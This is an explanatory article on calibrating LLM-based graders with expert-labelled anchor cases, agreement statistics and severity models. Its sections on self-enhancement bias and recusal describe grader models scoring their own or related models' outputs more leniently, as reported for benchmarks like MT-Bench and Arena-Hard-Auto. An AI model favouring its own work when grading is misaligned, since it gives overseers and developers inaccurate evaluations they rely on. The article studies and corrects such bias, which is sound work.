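# Calibrating Model-Based Graders, and Recusal When a Model Judges Its Own Output

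## What a model-based grader is and why it needs checking

A model-based grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores the output of other language models, and sometimes its own, against written instructions or a rubric (a set of criteria an answer has to meet). Research papers usually call it an "LLM judge", and engineers also say "autograder". The model being scored is called the candidate model. Companies use graders to test products before release, and benchmark makers use them to rank models. Developers also use the grades as rewards in training, as Ye, Wang and colleagues note in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), so an error in the grader affects the model being trained.

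### When a program, a person or a model should grade

A program can grade some answers without any judgement. It can check a bug fix by running the software's tests, or a flight booking by looking for the reservation in the airline's database, regardless of what the assistant told the customer. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such checks where possible because they are cheap and give the same result every time.

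They are also literal. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations. A researcher at the company then found that the checking program had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive set of tools. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, but the case is a good reason not to assume that a program's verdict is correct because it is mechanical.

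Many of the tasks people give a language model have no single right answer that a program can check. A summary, a piece of advice or a reply to an angry customer can be good in many ways, and the number of words it shares with a reference answer is a poor measure of its quality. Human judgement is the standard for these tasks, but it is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of model grading, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. A product team that changes its system every week cannot repeat such a study for every change.

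The same study supplied the main argument for using a model as a grader. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81% (two graders choosing at random would agree on half). So a model can stand in for people in grading open-ended answers, at least for ordinary chat questions. People are still needed to judge what people themselves find good, to grade answers that call for a specialist in law or medicine, and to establish the correct verdicts used to check the model.

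Official guidance divides the work in much the same way. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, reserves model graders for items whose answers a program cannot verify, and asks evaluators to validate the grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also asks them to treat the choice to automate as a design decision in its own right. Once grading is automatic, evaluators drift towards measuring what a machine can score easily, which may not be what they meant to measure.

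### Three ways of asking for a grade

Suppose a team wants a model to answer customers' questions about refunds. The team collects answers from several candidate models and has a grader pass or fail each one. It picks the strongest general-purpose model it can get as the grader, and that model is also one of the candidates. The team can choose from three common grading formats.

**Comparing two answers.** The grader sees a customer's question with two replies and says which is better, or declares a tie. If one reply gives the thirty-day limit and the exception for faulty goods, and the other gives only the limit, the grader should choose the first. Comparing two replies is easier than scoring one on its own, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Six candidates make 15 pairs for every question, and twenty make 190. The order of the replies can also affect the verdict, which researchers call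 position bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

A grader that gives scores sees one reply and returns a number, say 7 out of 10. This takes one call per reply, however many candidates there are. But the grader may give 7 to two replies that differ in ways a direct comparison would have shown, and a new version of the grader may give 6 to a reply that used to get 7. The team also has to decide which score counts as a pass.

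A model-based grader can judge a response against a list of yes-or-no items. In a refund example from Anthropic's guide, the grader decides whether the assistant showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. A program checks that the refund went through. The team then sets a rule that either every item must pass or a weighted total must reach a threshold. This format is practical for pass-or-fail decisions because a person can trace a failure to a particular item and read it. The guide suggests using a separate grader call for each dimension of quality and including an "Unknown" option so that the grader doesn't have to invent a verdict when it lacks information.

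A reference answer can help in any of these formats. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers to each question in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and its solution was added to the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3. A model can still misgrade a problem it is able to solve, as GPT-4 did with some of these questions when the wrong answers in front of it misled it.

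### Reliability and validity

People who design educational tests faced these problems long before language models existed, and their terms apply here too. Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when the measurement is repeated, so a reliable grader would give the same refund reply the same grade tomorrow. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American council for educational measurement, distinguishes one rater's consistency on repeated scoring from agreement among several raters. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a particular way for a particular use. In plain terms, a valid grader gives the right grade. Because validity depends on the use, a grader that is valid for tone may be worthless for accuracy about the refund policy.

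Reliability is much easier to test than validity, since it requires only repetition, not correct answers. But a grader that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable, whatever the answers said. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found milder versions of this bias in real graders. It tested 21 models, some as recent as March 2026, and put 16 of them through both a repetition test and a test for position bias. Two of the 16, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored at least 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect. The position test showed each pair of answers in both orders, so that an impartial grader would choose each position half the time. The two models departed from an even split by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, a bias that a repetition test alone would have missed. The bias is far from universal, since several stronger models,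 including Claude Opus 4.6, departed by less than one point.

Position bias is at least visible, but a grader can also ignore everything it should ignore and still miss what matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether a verdict holds steady when only surface features such as length or format change, and whether it moves when the quality being tested changes. Among graders matched for high steadiness, steadiness was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319. The graders noticed when a claim became broader, but largely missed it when a claim became firmer, such as when "may" changed to "will". The second kind of change is the dangerous one for the refund team, because a reply is wrong if it promises a refund that the policy says only may be given.

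Sometimes the error comes from the question a grader is asked, not from the grader itself. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* is a 2026 case study of several AI agents working together. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but their grader counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Three capable graders reproduced the miscounting when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The miscounting was also correlated with the condition under study, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise. Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence of validity when they all answer the same wrong question.

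Reliability is still worth checking, because a grader that contradicts itself from one run to the next cannot be right both times. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which borrows a statistical model from educational testing, therefore checks consistency first and compares only the graders that pass with human judgement. But a team should not treat better consistency as better grading. In the MT-Bench study, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under swapped answer order from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues still left the examples out of their default prompt, partly because high consistency "may not imply high accuracy".

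### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration is the usual way to correct a grader that is consistent but wrong. The word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. For human scorers, NCME defines it as the procedures, in training and in scoring, that bring them to a desired level of agreement. When an examination board hires teachers to mark essays, for example, it first gives them all the same essays, which experienced markers have already scored. A teacher who marks a grade too harshly learns to adjust.

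In machine learning and forecasting, "calibration" more often means the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A grader can have well-calibrated confidence without reliably agreeing with experts, or the reverse. If it reports 60% confidence in every verdict and is right 60% of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but four in ten of its verdicts are wrong. Another grader might match the experts on every case without ever reporting its confidence.

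Calibrating a grader means the same thing as calibrating the essay markers. The shared cases are called anchor cases, and the verdict taken as correct for each one is its reference label. That verdict can come from human experts or from a check that a program can run. (Test designers similarly use "anchor items", questions repeated across several versions of an exam so that scores on different versions can be compared.) A grader's severity is how far its scores fall below the reference labels on average, and a grader that scores above them on average is lenient. The video-editing company Descript calibrates its graders in roughly this way. According to Anthropic, it moved from grading by hand to model graders with criteria written by its product team, and people recalibrate them periodically.

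### Where the worry about self-grading came from

A grader that is equally lenient towards all candidates gives the refund team too many passes, but it may not change the candidates' ranking. Leniency towards one candidate is worse because it can change the ranking, and the candidate most likely to benefit is the one doing the grading.

Zheng and colleagues gave this suspicion its first well-known name, "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology for people's tendency to judge themselves more favourably than others. They compared six models' win rates under model graders with their win rates under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They wrote that they could not determine whether the bias existed, because the data were limited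 and the differences small. A controlled experiment would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

That caution was right, but later work did not always keep it. A model's verdicts can differ from people's for reasons other than self-preference. For example, a grader that favours long answers will favour its own if they are long. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reanalysed the votes released by the MT-Bench team, concluded that GPT-4 seemed to prefer its own responses, and advised telling stakeholders of a "slight bias". *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, defines self-enhancement as graders' tendency to favour their own outputs and goes straight on to remedies. Ye and colleagues also include it among twelve biases that graders may show.

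Real benchmarks have faced the refund team's situation. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic ranking of chat models, used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as its default grader while OpenAI's models were among the contestants. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that GPT models ranked slightly higher on average than in human rankings, and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Adding Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro as a second grader reduced the skew. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that graders which handle images as well as text also tended to score their own responses higher, and calls impartiality "fragile" when the grader is one of the models under evaluation. A grader's high scores for its own responses don't prove bias, since the responses may be good.

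Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than that output's quality warrants, beyond any leniency it shows to all outputs. The refund team's grader shows self-preference if it passes its own faulty replies more readily than equally faulty ones from the other candidates, but not if it passes more of its own replies because they state the policy more accurately. The team cannot distinguish these cases using pass rates alone.

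Recusal is the remedy that courts use for a judge with a stake in the case. In grading, it means that a model does not score its own outputs or those of a related model, such as one from the same family or one trained on its outputs. Based on tests by Ye and colleagues, the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* recommends a simple version of this rule, which is that the same model should not both write the answers and judge them. For the refund team, following the rule could make scores harder to compare. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use the same rubric and the same graders for all the outputs they compare, so that the result reflects the answers and not the marking. If the grader is recused only from its own replies, a second grader has to mark those, and it may be harsher or milder than the first. Unless both graders have scored the same anchor cases, the team will have removed a possible bias but will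 be comparing scores on two different scales.

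## Building the set of anchor cases

Examination boards have a detailed procedure for choosing the papers that all their markers score, and much of it carries over to model-based graders.

### How examination boards train their markers

NCES, the US government's education statistics centre, runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of schoolchildren. For each question that pupils answer in their own words, scoring staff print 200 sample responses. From these they choose anchor papers, which illustrate each score, and further papers for practice and for a qualifying test. A committee of educators, subject experts and curriculum specialists reviews the selection. (For a model-based grader, the practice and qualifying papers would count as anchor cases too.)

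After studying the anchor papers, scorers mark one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers on their own. According to NCES's *Practice Sets* (2008), each set covers the whole range of scores and includes stronger and weaker papers within a single score (a high 2 and a low 2), as well as some on the border between two scores. The trainer counts how many scorers gave each score and may ask one to explain a choice. The trainer then gives the correct score and the team discusses it.

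Scorers then take a qualifying test for all long answers and some short ones. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) describes two more sets of 10 to 12 papers for this test. To pass, a scorer must match the assigned score exactly on 90% of papers for two-point questions, 80% for three-point questions and 70% for questions with four to six points. A scorer who fails may work on probation, train further or leave the team for that question. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education is stricter and bars a scorer from a question after two failed attempts.

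Checks continue once live scoring begins. According to NCES's *NAEP Scoring*, supervisors re-read about 5% of each scorer's work, and the scoring system can show scorers papers that a team marked in an earlier year. Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores tests for US states, calls such pre-scored papers "validity responses" in *The Quest for Consistency* and recommends them as the best check on a scorer's accuracy.

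### What carries over to a model

The choice of papers, the qualifying test and the pre-scored papers all work for a model with little change. The discussion needs more change, because a person who hears why a paper earned a 2 will remember it the next day, but a model normally starts afresh with each grading call. The trainer's explanations therefore have to go into the grading prompt, as lines of the rubric or worked examples.

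Clarifying the rubric in writing may not be enough. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when a quality is loosely defined, a model falls back on its own notion of it, and that adding detail to the prompt corrects only a fraction of the resulting errors. The model's reported confidence does not drop when it falls back in this way, so a team that has clarified its rubric still has to retest the grader.

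Human qualifying tests are short, so chance strongly affects who passes. A scorer who matches the correct score on only 70% of papers in the long run still has about a 24% chance of passing a 20-paper test with a pass mark of 80%. NAEP has some protection against this because supervisors keep re-reading scorers' work. A model can mark 200 cases almost as easily as 20, so a longer test mainly requires more of the experts' time for labelling.

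*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide to human and automated scoring from the testing organisation ETS, advises that there is generally no single acceptable threshold. The right one depends on what the scores are for and what harm a wrong decision could do, so NAEP's pass marks are not a standard to copy. Both NAEP and Massachusetts also qualify scorers question by question. The same caution makes sense for models, because a grader that does well on refund replies may still mark medical advice badly.

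### Choosing the cases

Suppose 5% of the replies in the refund team's live traffic are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten wrong replies, far too few to estimate how often the grader misses one. The team should instead sample by quality, taking clear passes, clear failures and a good number of borderline replies, such as one that gives the thirty-day limit correctly but is vague about faulty goods. Anthropic suggests looking for real failures in the bug tracker and the support queue. It also advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. It learned this from its work on web search, where the model had to search for the weather but answer from memory who founded Apple.

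McCaffrey and colleagues also call for examples of atypical responses. For the refund team, these might be an empty reply, a reply in the wrong language, or one that answers a different question politely and well.

A set built this way overstates how common failures are, which changes how often the grader agrees with the labels. For example, a grader that passes 95% of good replies and fails 60% of bad ones agrees with the labels 77.5% of the time on a set that is half good and half bad. On live traffic with 5% bad replies, the same grader agrees about 93% of the time. To convert one figure into the other, the team needs to record how common each kind of case is in real use.

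The team also has to sort replies by quality before anyone has labelled them, which is difficult in practice. Rough first scores from the grader are good enough for most of the set. But if the grader mistakes a faulty reply for a good one, the team will find it only by luck, among the apparent passes. Some cases should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on the grader, such as customer complaints.

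### Including the grader's own outputs

The refund team's grader is also one of its candidates, so the anchor cases must include replies from the grader and from related models. Reference labels measure quality independently of the grader, so if the grader passes more of its own replies than of the others', the team can check whether those replies were better. Without labelled replies from the grader, the team can measure the grader's general leniency but not any extra leniency towards its own work.

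An overall agreement rate can easily hide a grader's lower agreement with experts on its own replies. Suppose the grader wrote 20 of the 200 replies in the anchor set. It agrees with the experts on 157 of the other 180 (87%) but on only 13 of its own 20 (65%). Its overall rate is still a respectable 85% (170 of 200).

The grader's own replies should also cover the same range of quality as the other replies in the set. If they are all clear passes, a grader that favours its own work will agree with every label, and the team will learn nothing about how it grades its own faulty replies. The strongest candidate may produce few faulty replies, so the team may have to search for them. The set should also include replies from related models, because a model trained on the grader's outputs may write much like the grader, which may then favour its replies too.

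### Labelling and settling disagreements

At least two experts should label every case separately. They should not see the grader's score, which could sway them, or know which model wrote the reply. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

When markers reach different verdicts, the rubric is often at fault. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* gives an example from a rubric for written answers. The original wording required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised wording asked for the required concept and two supporting details, which leaves less room for disagreement. Changes of this kind improved agreement between markers by up to 30%. Asking for something simpler is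 an easy way to raise agreement, but the Center adds that the new wording must still reflect what the question was meant to test.

Other disagreements remain even when the rubric is clear. Two experts may read it the same way and still differ over a reply that promises a refund "in most cases". If a team discards every such case, the remaining set will be easy and will make the grader look more accurate than it is. It is better to keep these cases and have the experts discuss them and agree on a label for each, with a third expert deciding if they can't.

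The team should keep both original labels next to the agreed one, along with the reason for the decision and the version of the rubric used. NAEP's trainers similarly keep notes on all scoring decisions and on refinements to scoring guides and sample papers. The team can later use the original labels to measure how often the two experts agreed and compare a grader's results with that rate. For example, a grader that matches the agreed labels on 80% of cases is doing reasonably well if the experts matched each other on only 78%.

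### Keeping some cases for the final check

The team now divides the labelled cases into two parts. It can use the tuning part freely to find the grader's mistakes, rewrite the rubric and supply worked examples for the prompt. It should leave the held-out part alone until the grader is finished. A grader whose prompt contains a case and its correct score will probably get that case right, but this is little evidence that it will score new cases correctly. The same problem arises less obviously if the team looks at the held-out results, changes the prompt and tests again on the same cases, so it needs new held-out cases after such a change. Replies to the same customer question should go into the same part, because an example in the prompt may reveal the correct scores for the other replies.

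Kocielnik and colleagues followed this pattern on a small scale. They had GPT-4o score 4,210 transcribed comments that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations, such as "open the jaws, and sweep down". It scored each comment from 1 to 5 on six qualities: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. To calibrate it, they selected 30 comments it had already scored, five for each quality: two with high scores (4 or 5), one with a middle score (3) and two with low scores (1 or 2).

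Two raters with surgical knowledge scored the 30 comments independently, without seeing the model's scores. When their scores differed by two points or more, they discussed the comment and settled on a score. When both had independently given the same score and the model had given a different one, the researchers added the comment to the rubric as a new example. They added at most two new examples for each described point on the scale. Requiring the raters to agree first was sensible because it kept one person's quirks out of the rubric.

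The raters then scored a second set of 30 comments that had not been used to make the changes. (The paper's results section says this set was randomly selected, but its methods section says it was drawn by score, like the first.) On five of the six qualities, GPT-4o agreed with the raters' average about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or slightly better. It did somewhat worse on encouragement. Timeliness was the hardest quality for both the raters and GPT-4o, probably because a single transcribed line gives little sign of when the surgeon spoke.

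The procedure is a good model, but the study has two limitations. Kocielnik and colleagues report agreement only for the amended rubric, so we can't tell how much the added examples helped. The sample of 30 comments is also very small, which makes the estimates imprecise. For encouragement, the kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) was 0.72, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 0.86, or from moderate to almost perfect agreement on the scale the researchers used.

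A labelled set stays useful when the grader changes. When the researchers gave the finished rubric to two other models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next, both scored within one point of GPT-4o about 90% of the time, but their exact scores agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's. The researchers recommend checking against human raters again whenever the scoring model changes.

### How many cases are enough

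The number of cases depends on how precisely the team wants to know the agreement rate. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the team expects agreement of about 85% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

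| Held-out cases | Margin of error when agreement is near 85% |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points |
| 50 | ±10 points |
| 100 | ±7 points |
| 196 | ±5 points |
| 784 | ±2.5 points |

These numbers cover only the held-out cases, so the tuning cases are extra. If two experts each spend three minutes on a case, 196 cases take about 20 hours of expert time, which most companies can afford. The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Ten replies to the same customer question give the team less information than replies to ten different questions.

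The team has to repeat the calculation for every rate it cares about. The false-pass rate uses only the replies that should fail. If 40 of the 196 should fail and the grader passes 20% of those, the margin is about 12 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 246 replies that should fail. In the earlier example, the grader agreed with the experts on 13 of its own 20 replies, which gives a margin of about 21 points. The 22-point gap between its own replies and the others is probably not due to chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 point to more than 40. A team that suspects self-preference therefore needs many more of the grader's own outputs than a proportional sample would include.

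Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures is for testing a product in early development, when each change tends to have a large and obvious effect. Fifty anchor cases would likewise be enough to expose a grader that is badly wrong, but too few to distinguish one that agrees with experts 85% of the time from one that agrees 80% of the time.

### Checking graders before they score

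Some teams use calibration examples only to confirm that a grader behaves sensibly before the real grading starts. In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) present a system that reads scientific papers and proposes research problems. They compared its proposals with those of three other systems, using graders from five companies: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The graders scored each proposal from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, without being told which system had produced it.

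Before the real scoring, Gharat and Komiyama tried each grader on a range of examples to see whether it applied the rubric in the intended direction. Some examples were vague ideas, some lacked formal detail, some were overloaded with technical terms, and some were strong formal problem statements tied to sources. They gave all five graders the same rubric and did not tune a separate prompt for any of them.

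This is a weaker test than NAEP's, because a grader that scores everything three points too low can still put weak and strong examples in the right order. Gharat and Komiyama also do not report the number of examples, the pass mark or the results, so readers cannot tell how hard the check was or whether a grader could have failed it.

The check also could not reveal a slant in the rubric, because a grader could follow the rubric perfectly and still favour SGHA as a result. The strong examples were formal problem statements, the form SGHA's own proposals take. The rubric also capped two of the ten scores at 6 for any proposal without such a statement, and none of the other three systems produced one.

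One of the rival systems ran on Claude Opus, a relative of the Claude grader. SGHA averaged 5.99 overall, and this rival averaged 5.84. If one of five graders had scored the rival 0.75 points too generously, the rival's average would have risen by 0.15, equal to the gap. Such favouritism would have worked against SGHA, so it cannot explain SGHA's lead. To check for it, Gharat and Komiyama would have needed calibration examples that included expert-labelled proposals from Claude Opus and from the other systems.

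## Measuring how far a grader departs from the anchor cases

Suppose the refund team has finished tuning its grader and runs it once on 100 held-out anchor cases. The experts passed 60 of the replies and failed 40. The grader passed 54 of the 60 replies that the experts passed and 10 of the 40 that they failed.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 54 | 10 | 64 |
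| Grader fails | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

### Agreement and kappa

The grader and the experts gave the same verdict on 54 + 30 = 84 replies, so their agreement is 84%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. A grader that passed 64% of replies at random would match an expert's pass in 0.64 × 0.60 = 38.4% of cases and an expert's fail in 0.36 × 0.40 = 14.4%, for a total agreement of 52.8%.

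Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance, from chance to perfect agreement, that the grader covers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 100 cases, the estimate's 95% interval is wide, from about 0.51 to 0.81.

A medical study shows why correcting agreement for chance matters. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of grading criteria for health advice to Japan and had two physicians review each criterion. Both approved 955 of 1,020 criteria (93.6%), and their overall agreement was 93.7%. At least one physician objected to each of the other 65 criteria, but they raised the same objection to only about one. They agreed so often almost entirely because they approved nearly everything. When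 the physicians judged whether a model's answers met the criteria, they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 judgements, but kappa was 0.51, which is well above chance.

Kappa and raw agreement both depend on the mix of cases, but they can move in opposite directions. If the grader had the same error rates on live traffic where 95% of replies are good, its agreement would rise to 89% but its kappa would fall to 0.36, because chance alone would produce 83% agreement.

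### The two kinds of error

The true-pass rate is the share of good replies that the grader passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false-pass rate is the share of bad replies that it passes, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false-pass rate usually matters more to a team deciding whether to release a product, because it shows what share of bad replies the check would miss.

These rates change if bad replies become easier or harder to spot, but not merely because bad replies become rarer. An anchor set with many borderline replies may therefore give a higher false-pass rate than the team would see in live traffic. A team can also use the two rates to correct the grader's pass rate on unlabelled replies.

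Comparing overall pass rates would have hidden most of the grader's errors. The grader wrongly passed 10 replies and wrongly failed 6, for a total of 16 mistakes. Because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, it passed 64 replies overall, only 4 more than the experts' 60.

The false-pass rate rests on only 40 cases, too few for the simple margin-of-error formula to be reliable. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval for samples this small. Here it runs from about 14% to 40%, so the team can't tell whether its grader passes one bad reply in seven or two in five.

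Medical studies often report macro F1 instead. The F1 score for a verdict falls when the grader misses cases that should get that verdict or gives it to cases that shouldn't. For passes it is 2 × 54 / (2 × 54 + 10 + 6) = 0.87, and for fails it is 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 6 + 10) = 0.79. Macro F1 is their plain average, 0.83. A grader that passed everything would agree with the experts on 60% of the cases, but its macro F1 would be only 0.375 because it would score zero on fails.

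### Scores on a scale

On a scale from 0 to 10, a grader that gives 7 where the experts gave 8 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives 2. Ordinary kappa treats both as plain disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference, so a six-point error counts 36 times as much as a one-point error:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired scores) / (mean squared difference if chance paired the same scores)

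It needs two companions: severity (the experts' average score minus the grader's) and spread, which is how widely the scores vary, as measured by the standard deviation. Here are five replies with scores from the experts and from two graders:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Harsh grader | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
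| Timid grader | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1.4 |

Both graders put the replies in the right order, so their rank correlation with the experts would be 1. But the harsh grader scores every reply two points too low, so if the pass mark is 6, it fails reply C, which the experts passed. The timid grader has a severity of zero, but its scores have half the experts' spread, so it scores the worst reply two points too high and the best reply two points too low.

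Weighted kappa is 0.80 for both graders (1 − 4/20 for the harsh one and 1 − 2/10 for the timid one). A team that reported only this number would not know which fault its grader had. Adding two points would fix the harsh grader but make the timid one worse.

### Separating harsh graders from hard questions

Severity is easy to calculate when every grader has scored the same cases, but harder when graders have scored different ones. If one grader averages 5 and another averages 7, the first may be harsher, or it may have marked weaker candidates or harder questions.

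Many-facet Rasch measurement, which the measurement specialist John Michael Linacre set out in a 1989 book of that name, estimates these influences together. In its usual form,

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

where P_k is the probability of a score of *k* and P_(k−1) that of the score one step lower. B is the general quality of a candidate's output, D is the difficulty of the question, C is the grader's severity, and F_k is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so all four quantities are in the same unit, called a logit.

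Pass-or-fail grading has only one step, so F can be set to zero. If a candidate has a quality of 2 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5, a grader with a severity of 0.5 gives log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of a pass, while a severity of 1.5 lowers the log-odds to 0, or a 50% chance. After fitting the model to all the scores, the team can estimate what each candidate would have received from a grader of average severity.

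The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Quality is a single dimension. If one grader rewards tone and another rewards accuracy, one severity figure for each cannot describe the difference.
- Severity is the same for every candidate and question. A grader that is lenient only towards its own output breaks this assumption, and the team would have to add a separate term for that pairing to detect it.
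- Scores are independent once quality, difficulty and severity are known. Two graders from the same model family may instead make the same mistakes.
- The graders' work overlaps. If two graders share no cases or candidates, the data cannot separate harsh marking from weak output, which is why anchor cases are useful here too.

Rasch severity is also relative to the other graders, so to find out which graders are too harsh by the experts' standard, the team must include the experts' labels in the model as another grader. Otherwise, the team will mistake an error that all the graders share for a property of the candidates.

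This correction achieves more when graders differ more in severity. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, applied a simpler, related method to 60,896 physician judgements of medical chat answers. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual cases, and includes real differences in quality between the answers. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for severity would therefore do little for the physicians in this study. Model graders vary much more, as the comparison below on the same medical data shows.

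### Why agreement between experts is the yardstick

The right comparison for the grader's 84% is the rate at which experts agree with each other, because experts make mistakes too. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict on 90% of replies, and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect grader would agree with any one expert only 90% of the time, and with the majority verdict of three experts about 97% of the time.

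When the labels contain errors, agreement between experts is a better target for a grader than perfect agreement with the labels, provided that the grader and the experts face the same test. Scoring both against a majority verdict would favor an expert whose own vote helped decide it. The usual solution is to leave one expert out and measure how well that expert and the grader each agree with the others.

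Better cases can raise agreement among experts, however. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, against 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the uncertainty came only from medicine itself, they disagreed on nearly the same share, 13.4%. If the refund team's experts keep disagreeing, the team should check whether the cases leave out something the experts need, such as the date of purchase, before it accepts a low standard for the grader.

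### Deciding whether a grader is good enough

Essay scoring has some well-known numerical thresholds. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed four for deciding whether a machine's scores are close enough to human ones:

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human scores | at least 0.70 |
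| Drop from human–human agreement to machine–human agreement | no more than 0.10 |
| Difference between machine and human averages | no more than 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any subgroup of test takers | no more than 0.10 standard deviations |

The checks are more useful together than any one is alone. The harsh grader in the earlier example passes the first check with 0.80 but fails the third, because its two-point severity is about 0.7 standard deviations. The timid grader passes both, so a team would still need to compare the spreads. For model grading, the subgroups could be candidate models, and the last check would show whether a grader scored one candidate more generously than the others. The cut-offs are conventions, however, and a correlation of 0.70 means the machine's scores account for only about half the variance in the human scores.

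Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the fixed cut-off with a statistical comparison against people. Their test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 examples. For example, with three experts called Ana, Ben and Carla, the team sets Ana's labels aside and checks, case by case, whether Ana or the grader agrees better with Ben and Carla. If Ben, Carla and the grader all fail a reply that Ana passed, the grader wins that case. A tie counts as a win for both.

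Suppose Ana does at least as well as the grader on 92% of 100 cases, and the grader does at least as well as Ana on 88%. Her lead is 4 percentage points. Because human labels cost more, the grader is allowed to trail by a set margin, and it counts as beating Ana if her lead is significantly smaller than that margin. The team then repeats the comparison with Ben and with Carla, and corrects for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half the experts.

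The choice of margin can change the result. In the example, the grader would beat Ana with a 20-point margin but not with a 10-point one. Calderon and colleagues used 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, reasoning that experts cost the most. Their defaults are therefore most lenient toward the grader when it is compared with experts, who are usually needed because mistakes matter. A team grading medical or legal answers has good reason to choose a smaller margin and label more cases.

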